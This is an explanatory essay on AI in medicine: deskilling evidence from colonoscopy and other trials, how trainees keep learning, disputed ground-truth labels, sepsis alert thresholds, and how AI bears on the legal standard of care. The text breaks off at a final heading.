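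Several services now draft appeals against health insurers' denials. Their advertised success rates are weak evidence that they help, because insurers in Medicare Advantage already reverse about four in five of the denials that people appeal. The larger benefit would come from people who would not otherwise have appealed. If these services led another 100 people to appeal and only half won, 50 more people would get care.

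But AI can make a bad claim persuasive as easily as a good one, and an office that receives three times as many polished letters may read each less carefully. Some errors also harm the sender. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had made up, and many of those people were representing themselves. A letter that says "the carer stopped coming in March, please correct the record" carries little of this risk, since the daughter can check every word herself.

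### What the public wants

The best-known study of public preferences is a choice experiment with 1,027 Danish adults, published by Thomas Ploug and colleagues in 2021. Respondents repeatedly chose between imaginary hospital AI systems that differed in six features, and the researchers calculated how much each feature influenced the choices. Whether a physician had final responsibility for the decision carried 46.8% of the weight, an explanation of the decision 27.3%, and testing for discrimination 14.8%. The other three features, including accuracy, shared the remaining 11% or so. A feature's weight in such an experiment depends on how much it varies between the options, and people choosing between two good systems can decide on other grounds, so the result doesn't show that Danes care little about accuracy.

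The study predates ChatGPT, but later results are similar. Felix Busch and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries during 2023. Over half viewed AI in health care favourably, though patients in poorer health were less positive. About 70% preferred explainable AI, and about 73% wanted physicians to lead the decisions. Both studies concern AI that a hospital uses. A chatbot on someone's own phone offers explanations but no physician who is responsible for them, and millions of people use one anyway. They may care less about having a responsible physician than they tell researchers, or they may be unable to see one promptly.

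In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about six in ten American adults said they would like more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Many of the daily users Beacock and colleagues interviewed felt more capable in their own affairs, but few felt they could influence institutions or the technology itself. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do to society.

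## Teaching: how judgment is passed on

A chatbot can help the daughter prepare her questions, but in the morning she still needs a doctor who can answer them, and that doctor had to learn from someone. Teaching judgment requires a person who has it, time during the working day to teach, and learners who still do the work themselves. On the ward, for example, the consultant knows why it matters that a patient got out of her chair slowly. The consultant has ten minutes at the bedside to show the student, who examines the patient himself.

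AI could take away any one of these and leave the rest. The consultant might lose her ability to notice such things after years of reading the panel. The hospital might use her ten minutes for another patient. Or the student might read the panel first and learn mainly to agree with it.

Losing a skill (deskilling) and never acquiring it (never-skilling) both matter less if nobody needs the skill any more. Most of the clinical evidence concerns experienced doctors, so it is about deskilling and is only weak evidence about never-skilling.

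### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed an AI detection system in late 2021. During a trial, the centres used the system on some days and not on others, so doctors who now used AI regularly still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before installation. They excluded the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation to allow time for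 the doctors to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Colonoscopies | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance alone (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when a detection system was on.

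The bottom row of the table shows that even with the system on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before they ever used it, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefit, because the unaided doctors in them had already got worse. But a change in something other than AI could also explain the fall in both groups.

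Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. They were slightly younger, and the adjustment for age used only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over. But more of them were men, who tend to have more adenomas.

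Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether the trial had randomly assigned all the later patients to the unaided group. She also notes that detection was below the American target of 35%. The centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, which may partly be regression to the mean, since more ordinary results usually follow an unusually good three months. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

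A comparison with a nearby centre without AI would have helped a great deal, because a similar fall there would have suggested that the waiting lists were the cause. The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

### What later studies found

The most direct follow-up is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is easier to record than an adenoma because confirming an adenoma requires a laboratory test.

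| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse after using it than before. The result for the experienced doctors is precise enough that a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, though the two studies measured different things.

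Both studies could still be right, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the system is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive rather than forgotten how to find an adenoma. That would be easier to fix than a lost skill, but it would still hurt patients in a hospital that has AI in only some rooms.

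The trial is less reassuring about never-skilling. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of experience in the last phase than in the first, but after adjustment they were no better at finding polyps. AI may have held them back, or they may have already levelled off, as trainees in another study did after about 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a change in either direction.

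The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the others did not change. The study took place at one centre, and some of the researchers had helped to develop the system. Overall, the evidence that AI deskills colonoscopists is weaker now than when the Polish study appeared.

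All of this concerns spotting things on a screen. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of judgment in a broader sense. It followed a North American hospital system for a year after it began using AI to draft radiation plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster. After some months, one specialist said "My intuition is rusting", and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study used interviews, workshops and sessions in which participants thought aloud as they worked, with 42 participants in all. These methods are good for finding out that clinicians feel less sharp, but they can't measure how much worse their plans would be without the software.

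### Surgical trainees who lost their turn

Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) is about trainees whose teachers were as skilled as ever but no longer needed them. Beane spent two years comparing open and robotic surgery at five sites and interviewed surgeons at leading American teaching hospitals.

In an open operation, the surgeon needs more than two hands. The trainee holds tissue aside, stitches, and takes over more of the operation as she improves. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the camera and several instruments from a console, so he can do nearly everything alone. The trainee often ends up at a second console, watching. The surgeon can still give her a turn, but this now slows the operation and adds risk without giving him any help.

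A minority of trainees became competent anyway, through practices their programmes didn't officially approve of. They specialised in robotics early, at the expense of general training. They also spent long hours on simulators and recorded operations, and sought out chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane calls this "shadow learning". A hospital could hardly adopt it as a training policy, because the last practice involves beginners operating on patients with little supervision.

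The robots weren't AI, and they affected manual work rather than diagnosis. But clinical judgment is taught through a similar bargain between expert and trainee. Junior doctors take histories and write discharge summaries because somebody has to, and they learn by doing it. If software writes the summary, the hospital has less reason to let a junior do it slowly. Judgment is easier to protect than surgical skill in one respect, because trainees can form their own opinion of a patient while the consultant makes the decision, whereas two people can't make the same incision. The trainees still need access to the patient and someone to tell them where they went wrong.

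### Programmers learning a new library

The clearest experiment on never-skilling comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior software engineers a task that required a library (a package of ready-made code) they hadn't used before. A randomly chosen half got an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help.

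The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a fairly large difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance, so they seem to have learned less without saving much time. Screen recordings suggested that people who asked the assistant to explain things kept much of the learning, and that people who let it do the work lost the most. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener learners to begin with.

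Results from other trials vary. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Again, those who asked for explanations gained most. In another trial, with 117 participants, ChatGPT improved people's essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Across trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved performance at first but harmed it once the help was removed, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

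Shen and Tamkin quizzed engineers straight after a single task, which is very different from five years of medical training. Their result applies best to a trainee meeting something new, such as a first patient with a rare blood disease. Learning may be harder on a ward than in a code editor, because a programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs, while a doctor who discharges someone too early may never find out. But a trainee doctor has colleagues who ask her to justify her decisions, and the engineers did not.

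Learners can also pick up a system's mistakes. In a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, people who did a medical-themed classification task with advice from a biased AI system kept making its errors after the advice stopped. A trainee who learns from a flawed discharge panel might therefore repeat its mistakes at a hospital that has never installed it.

### Professional expertise as a commons

Lovett (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*, argues that professional expertise is subject to the "tragedy of the commons" that Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. When herders share a pasture, each gets the full value of every cow he adds, but all of them share the damage to the grass, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Similarly, an employer who automates junior work keeps all the savings, while every employer in the profession shares the later shortage of experts.

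| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Employers hire experts from a shared pool, whoever trained them | Good for most professions, and a standard explanation of why firms train too little |
| People become experts largely by doing junior work under supervision | Good, though other routes may be possible |
| AI leads employers to hire fewer juniors | Some in the most exposed occupations, mixed elsewhere |
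| The remaining juniors learn less if AI does the difficult part | Trials point both ways |
| Checking an AI system properly requires the expertise that junior work builds | Plausible and partly supported |
| The pool of experts therefore shrinks | A prediction that nobody has yet observed |

Employers have always been tempted to let someone else pay for training. Lovett argues that they trained experts anyway, without meaning to, because they needed juniors to do junior work. AI removes that need, so the training disappears too.

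The evidence on jobs comes mainly from Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who studied American payroll records. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% relative to less exposed work between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew. In their August 2026 update, the gap for young workers was 19%. But a Danish study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours in the first two years of generative AI. A medical licence requires years of supervised practice, so Lovett also expects medicine to be less vulnerable than software or legal research, but the requirement does not guarantee what trainees do during those years.

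Lovett calls the shrinking pool a prediction, but he is less careful when he cites the Polish study and treats a gap between assisted performance and unaided ability as firmly established. The Norwegian trial tested for such a loss and didn't find one.

### A department that stops training

A hypothetical region with ten radiology departments, each employing 20 specialists, illustrates the incentives. Every year, one specialist retires from each department and one trainee there completes the five-year training. Trainees used to cover the cost of their training by reading routine scans. AI now reads those scans, and a department can save €200,000 for each specialist it doesn't train. Each missing specialist eventually costs the region €500,000 in temporary staff and delayed care. Because specialists move freely between jobs, the ten departments share that cost equally.

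| Who stops training | Saving for a department that stops | Its share of the shortage | Result for that department |
|---|---|---|---|
| One department | €200,000 | €50,000 | €150,000 better off |
| All ten | €200,000 | €500,000 | €300,000 worse off |

Each department does better by stopping training, whatever the others do, but if all ten stop, they all end up worse off than if they had continued. A department that resumed training alone would spend €200,000 to get back €50,000. If its trainees always stayed, it would bear the full €500,000 loss from not training them, so it would have good reason to continue. The argument is therefore weakest where people rarely change employer.

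The delay makes the problem easy to miss. For the first five years after all ten stop, existing trainees continue to qualify and the region keeps its 200 specialists. It then loses ten a year, leaving 150 at the end of the tenth year.

A region with good AI may need fewer than 200 radiologists. That is a good reason to train fewer people, but somebody still has to plan how many. Suppose the region needs only 120. It reaches that number after 13 years, and the decline does no harm until then. But to have new specialists ready by that time, the departments must start training again in year eight, when they still have 170 radiologists and no shortage.

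Elinor Ostrom showed that communities often manage real pastures well by agreeing on rules and watching one another, and Lovett doesn't think the tragedy of the commons is inevitable either. In this region, charging all ten departments a levy and using it to pay them €200,000 for each specialist they train would remove the incentive to stop training.

### When experts teach the system

Experts also teach software, first by labeling the data that developers train it on. When experts disagree, deciding whose label counts is a question about standards. Once the system is in use, clinicians teach it mostly by correcting it, and the effect of a correction is easy to overestimate.

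If the ward doctor deletes from the record the carer who stopped coming in the spring, the panel can recalculate this patient's score, but the model doesn't change. To change how it scores the next patient, someone has to collect the corrections, work out which are right, retrain the model, check that the new version isn't worse for other patients, and release it. Medical regulation slows this down for good reasons. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers get a plan for certain future changes approved in advance, but an update outside that plan may need a new review.

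Forty corrections added to 200,000 training records make up 0.02% of the data and may leave the model almost unchanged. But a person who read them might notice, for instance, that all forty errors came from the same outdated social-care feed.

A consultant who corrects a junior doctor can see the next week whether he has learned, but when she corrects the panel she usually hears nothing back, like the hospital pharmacist whose comments on alerts went unanswered. It wouldn't be hard for a developer to tell her what happened to her report. There seems to be little published evidence on how often clinicians' corrections change a medical model.

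When the radiation specialists became uneasy about the AI, Ehsan and colleagues added a display to the planning software showing who had made each decision about a plan, when, and why. A trainee could then see that a senior physicist had rejected a suggested dose and read the reason, so people could learn from the correction even if the software never did. Managers could not see these records, and clinicians could hide their names. Without these protections, people might well leave the reasons blank.

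### Nobody mourns logarithm tables

Before pocket calculators, an engineer who wanted to multiply 347 by 829 looked up the logarithms of both numbers in a table, added them, and looked up the result in reverse. This works because

$$\log(ab) = \log a + \log b$$

Generations of students practised a method of calculation that all but vanished when calculators arrived, yet engineers still built sound bridges. Anyone who worries that students will no longer learn to judge a discharge unaided has to explain why losing that skill would be different.

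Yao replies by separating three claims that people tend to confuse. A *task* is obsolete if people no longer have to do it. A *skill* may then become less worth teaching, though it often survives among specialists or as a way of noticing that a number looks wrong. *Formation* is obsolete only if the practice that used to build a capacity no longer matters, and this doesn't follow from the other two claims. Nobody needs the few pages a student writes for an essay, but writing them may teach the student what counts as evidence.

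The distinction seems right, but it is too easily used to defend any exercise. Teachers could have said that logarithm tables built patience and a feel for the size of numbers, and they may have been right. Yao offers no test for telling a formative exercise from a merely traditional one. An obvious one would be to let some trainees skip the exercise, then compare their judgment on a different task with that of trainees who did it. If junior doctors who never wrote a discharge summary were just as good at spotting an unsafe discharge, the hospital could reasonably hand the summaries to software.

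Some skills are also worth keeping in case the systems that replace them fail. Yao lists navigation by the stars among tasks that most people have given up. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching it too, but brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. How much effort to put into keeping a skill depends on how often the system fails and how quickly someone could relearn the skill. If a hospital's discharge panel goes down for an afternoon, its doctors need to know already how to manage without it.

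### Keeping trainees reasoning

Most proposed teaching methods make learners think for themselves before they use the software. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a supervision method called DEFT-AI, in which trainees state their own diagnostic reasoning before they look at the AI's. The review also suggests giving students AI-written lists of diagnoses that contain plausible but physiologically impossible entries, and asking them to find the mistakes. Oral case presentations would let examiners check whether students understand the work they have handed in.

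Others want regular practice with the system off. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend such practice for working doctors, along with separate records of their performance with and without AI. They argue that doctors who spend less effort on spotting polyps may put more effort into examining the whole bowel, a change they call skill reallocation. They regard this shift as dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading.

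These methods are sensible, but hardly anyone has tested them on clinicians. The review cites a 2025 trial in which medical students with an AI-driven learning platform scored 84.5 on average, compared with 81.7 for those without it. The platform was also associated with a 41.5% increase in daily study time, which might explain the whole difference. Exam marks also don't show whether a student can exercise clinical judgment.

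The best test of the underlying idea is an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, reported by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024). The students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answers, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then did 17% worse than the control group in an exam taken without AI. The hint version raised practice scores by 127%, but its users did only about as well as the control group in the exam, which suggests that the hints largely prevented the harm without making the students better at maths.

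A hospital could run a similar trial by giving some trainees regular sessions without AI and testing everyone unaided a year later. But the sessions would put some patients at a disadvantage. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. At those rates, a clinic that switched AI off for 100 of its 1,000 yearly colonoscopies would miss adenomas in about eight more patients. Many of these adenomas would be small and harmless, but the patients would still have a fair claim to know about the arrangement. Trainees could avoid this risk to patients by practicing on recorded procedures, if that maintained their skill as well as live procedures do.

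## Setting standards: who decides what counts as correct

Whoever marks a trainee's answers on recorded colonoscopies has already decided what counts as an adenoma. Developers make the same kind of decision when they choose the labels that serve as a system's ground truth. Someone must also set the threshold at which the system issues an alert. A third standard, set outside the software, is what the law and the profession expect of doctors who have such a system available. The ward doctor can override the discharge panel every day without changing any of these standards.

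### Five radiology tools and their answer keys

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) reports on 11 months of observation in the radiology department of a large American hospital, where 23 managers, most of them practising radiologists, were deciding whether to adopt five AI tools. Developers had reported high scores for all five, usually as an AUC, the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. The hospital then tested each tool using the hospital's own images, labelled by its own experts.

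| Tool | Reported score | Developers' correct answer | Hospital's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 (a measure of overlap) | One expert's outline, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist's outline |
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
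| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists' diagnoses | Two senior radiologists' consensus |

All five tools did worse than the managers expected. One manager complained that the brain tool's tumour outline included half the scalp. The managers first suspected the tools, then looked at how people had produced the labels. They found that readers had labelled images for the mammogram tool without seeing the patient's earlier ones, which would be malpractice in clinical work but was meant to keep the comparison with the software fair.

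Finally, the radiologists came to doubt their own labels. When the neuroradiologists projected one of their reference outlines on a screen, they couldn't agree that it was right, and each described a different way to draw it. A paediatric radiologist admitted she had no idea how consistent she and her colleagues were. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that labels record what experts decided but leave out how they cope with uncertainty, for example by checking old images or ringing a colleague.

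This convincingly explains why the managers stopped trusting the scores, but it doesn't show that the tools were bad. For mammograms, the developers had used biopsies to decide what was correct, while the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's reading, so some of the tool's apparent mistakes may have been the radiologist's. The managers recognised this, saying that the tool and the radiologist had both often been wrong. They remained unsure about the two breast tools and took the other three further. These included even the brain tool, because the existing way of measuring tumours was so poor that they thought almost anything would improve on it.

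### How much depends on the labels

Experts disagree on many images that end up with a single label. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test set of 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists read independently. All five saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, on 32 of them, and all five ruled it out on 200. They were split on the other 268. A majority vote would give each of those a firm yes or no. Test accuracy measures agreement with the labels, which is why *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns against reading 94% accuracy as being right about 94% of patients.

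Developers can also raise agreement by choosing whom to ask. For *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, five surgeons marked the blood in 60 images from spine operations, and their outlines had an average overlap score of 0.66, where 1 means identical. The researchers then kept only the three most consistent surgeons, and the score rose to 0.78. That gives the model a clearer target, but the three surgeons can agree and still be wrong, and the two excluded surgeons may have noticed something the others missed. In veterinary radiology, the commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects to a study that counted the AI's own reading among the votes that determined the correct answer.

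Changing the labels can change the conclusion of a study. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI system. AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were judged by the labels in the public database that supplied the images. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then regraded the images. They found 23 of the 50 too uncertain to classify, and decided that five of the 25 knees labelled healthy had arthritis. On the 27 clear images, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

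A real benefit is harder to detect with fewer images, but the benefit was also not significant when the researchers counted all the uncertain knees as healthy, or all as arthritic. Baltay and colleagues don't claim that their panel was right and the database wrong. The panel's members often disagreed before they discussed the cases, and they may have been stricter graders. Results from students may also not apply to clinicians. But the problem applies to any study of automation bias that relies on disputed labels, because a reader who rejects the AI's wrong answer gets no credit if the label contains the same mistake.

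Some disagreement among physicians is avoidable. OpenAI tests language models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations whose answer key consists of physicians' verdicts on whether a reply meets some criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Hardly any of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. A developer could therefore get somewhat firmer labels by writing clearer cases, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation, and most of it remains unexplained.

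A better test doesn't always exist. *The problem with the 'truth'* discusses endometriosis, for which surgery has long been the reference standard despite its known limitations. A developer who needs labels for MRI scans therefore has to take a side in an unsettled medical debate. Outside medicine, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who work on AI systems against human trafficking for *Beyond the principle-practice gap*. They point out that developers often treat the choice of ground truth as a technical matter. Yet some systems count features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking even though consenting sex workers' advertisements also contain them, and those workers may then come under investigation.

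Sometimes a label contains a judgment about which mistake is worse. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a well-known data set that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Its creators took the descriptions from a field guide and grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. This is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but nobody can tell from the data which species were known to be poisonous.

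### Where to set the threshold

The same judgment determines when a system should raise an alert. Suppose a patient has a probability *p* of sepsis. If the staff treat her and she doesn't have it, they do her some harm and take time from other patients. Call this cost *C*<sub>FP</sub>, for a false positive. If they don't treat her and she does have it, the cost is *C*<sub>FN</sub>, for a false negative. Treating her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*<sub>FP</sub>, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*<sub>FN</sub>. Treating is better when the second is larger, which works out as

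$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the alert threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. A hospital that sets its sepsis alert at 10% is therefore treating a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has said so.

Suppose 100 patients have sepsis risks between 10% and 20%, averaging 15%. Lowering the model's alert threshold from 20% to 10% would catch 15 more cases and cause 85 more false alarms. If we count each false alarm as one unit of harm and each missed case as nine, the change prevents 135 units and causes 85. If we count a missed case as four, it prevents only 60 and still causes 85. More evidence about the model's accuracy can't settle whether nine or four is right. Whoever chooses the ratio has set a clinical standard, much as if they had written a guideline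 on when to suspect sepsis.

The rule assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that every false alarm does the same harm. The second assumption often fails because alert fatigue makes each additional false alarm more harmful. One threshold also can't suit every patient, because a false alarm can lead to a large dose of fluid, which may be more dangerous for a frail patient than for a young one.

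The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, shows who makes this choice in practice. Epic, the records company that built it, recommended a cut-off between 5 and 8 on the model's scale, and a hospital committee at Michigan Medicine chose 6. In a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays there. At a cut-off of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 in which sepsis occurred.

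About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, or roughly seven false alarms for each true one. But most of the true alerts concerned patients who were already getting timely antibiotics. Only 183 concerned patients who weren't, so there were about 37 other alerts for each one that could have made a difference. A committee might reasonably accept 37 interruptions to catch one neglected case of sepsis, but it would need to know that ratio when deciding.

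Epic replied that the study had used a low threshold, suited to a rapid-response team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and nurses on the wards would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. Both points are fair, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the 67% missed in the study. Epic's reply also shows that the right threshold depends on who will respond to the alert, which the developer can't know in advance. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model, changed how it defined the onset of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it.

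A hospital can have the same effect by changing a label. In the chest X-ray pilot that Lebovitz and colleagues observed, managers reclassified an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many scans went to the front of the queue. The managers may well have been right that most enlarged hearts are not urgent, but a patient whose scan was delayed as a result would have had no way to find out why.

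### When using AI becomes a duty

In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the doctor met the standard of care, the level of skill and care the law expects of a competent professional. Courts have traditionally judged this by what other doctors do. Under the English *Bolam* test of 1957, a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, judges may reject such a practice if it has no logical basis. American courts have also relied heavily on custom, but in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, endorsed a test of reasonable care that gives custom less authority.

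If custom sets the standard, adoption can change the law without a decision by any judge or legislature. A doctor who works without a sepsis model is following common practice if one hospital in ten uses one. If nine in ten do, she may have to explain why she works without it, even if the model hasn't improved and the hospitals bought it to save time. The American Medical Association's 2026 survey suggests that American medicine is still far from that level of adoption for diagnosis. No reported ruling yet seems to have found a doctor negligent merely for not using an AI system.

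Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* that once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at some diagnosis, malpractice law will require its use. A doctor who overrides it will then take a "terrible malpractice risk", a prediction that fits the later experiments with mock jurors. They predict that hospitals will need fewer diagnosticians and train fewer, and that eventually most new medical records will contain the system's own diagnoses, leaving nobody with independent data to correct it. They call this a *diagnostic monoculture*.

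The last step is strongest for treatment. If every patient with certain symptoms gets drug A because the system recommends it, the records can never show that drug B would have worked better. It is weaker for diagnosis, because biopsies and later illness can reveal some mistakes no matter who or what made the diagnosis.

Froomkin and colleagues propose to remedy this by writing meaningful human participation into the standard of care. They accept that this will be expensive, since hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor. Some patients could also be misdiagnosed if the doctor overrides a better system, and the proposal leaves open how to balance those patients' interests against society's interest in keeping doctors involved.

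Later writers doubt that better performance is enough to create a duty. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that doctors have to adopt or rely on a system only if their institution has endorsed it and they can learn enough about it to make an informed judgment in the case before them. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, reach a similar view through *professional exigibility*, their term for what someone could reasonably demand of a particular professional in her actual circumstances. They list factors that bear on it, none decisive on its own, including how well researchers have validated the system for patients like hers, whether guidelines recommend it, how much training she has had, and whether she can question or override it.

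Tambone and colleagues give the example of two clinicians who have access to the same validated system. One has had training and support, and works where the system is part of the daily routine. The other has it on her computer but has had no training or support. A court might reasonably expect more of the first. Professional exigibility isn't a new legal duty, and Tambone and colleagues say that it doesn't establish liability by itself. It separates what the profession's standard was from whether this person could have met it.

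That helps a doctor who had the right to override but lacked the time or knowledge to use it. It could also reward neglect, since a hospital that never trains its staff lowers the standard they can be held to. Tambone and colleagues respond that the organisation's responsibility has to be examined alongside the doctor's, which seems right, though the injured patient may then have to prove a case against a hospital. A long list of factors also doesn't much help a doctor who wants to know right away whether she may ignore the panel.

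Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, borrows the lawyer Lawrence Lessig's phrase "code is law". He argues that choices about training data, what a model optimises and how the screen presents its output already work like medical regulation, because they direct doctors' attention. The comparison is helpful for defaults such as the green discharge panel, but a doctor can reject a default, which she usually can't do with a law. How closely a default resembles a law depends on the effort and consequences of refusing it.

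Aiersilan would treat the doctor and the AI as one unit responsible for the diagnosis. But only people and organisations can pay damages or apologise, so the doctor might end up answering for both. He also wants hospitals to shield clinicians who override a flawed recommendation, but a doctor who correctly rejects bad advice rarely gets sued for it. Doctors would find it easier to refuse the AI's advice if hospitals instead protected those whose reasonable overrides turn out to be mistaken.

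### How professions try to keep control

Professional bodies have begun to write their own rules. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised that a physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and that merely implementing the recommendation may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. It also said that a physician who departs from the recommendation should document the reason. This is fairer than the one-sided box on the ward, but it governs how individual doctors use a system and gives them no say over the system's labels or threshold.

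Hospital committees can set these standards. At Duke Health, a committee reviews clinical algorithms before staff start using them and again afterwards. Such review is far from universal. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, mostly supplied by the company that made their records system. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had checked their accuracy on local patients and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals that had not run these checks were relying on someone else's evidence that the model suited their patients. Even a hospital that checks accuracy may never discuss how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed case.

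Nurses have mostly used collective bargaining, perhaps because they sit on these committees less often. In April 2024, members of the California Nurses Association protested outside a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco against the use of AI without enough evidence or consultation. Kaiser answered that its tools don't replace human assessment. In January 2026, nearly 15,000 nurses went on strike at three New York hospital systems, and their demands included limits on AI. According to the New York State Nurses Association, the contracts that ended the strike at Montefiore and Mount Sinai included safeguards on AI.

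The effect of such a clause depends on its wording. A promise not to replace nurses with software protects their jobs but doesn't change the sepsis alert's threshold. A right to see the alert's error rates and to make the hospital reconsider the threshold would let nurses help set the standard they work to. Nurses know better than anyone how a false alarm disrupts a busy night. But a union also has to protect its members, and a threshold that reduces interruptions for nurses isn't necessarily the best one for patients.

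### Professions have interests too

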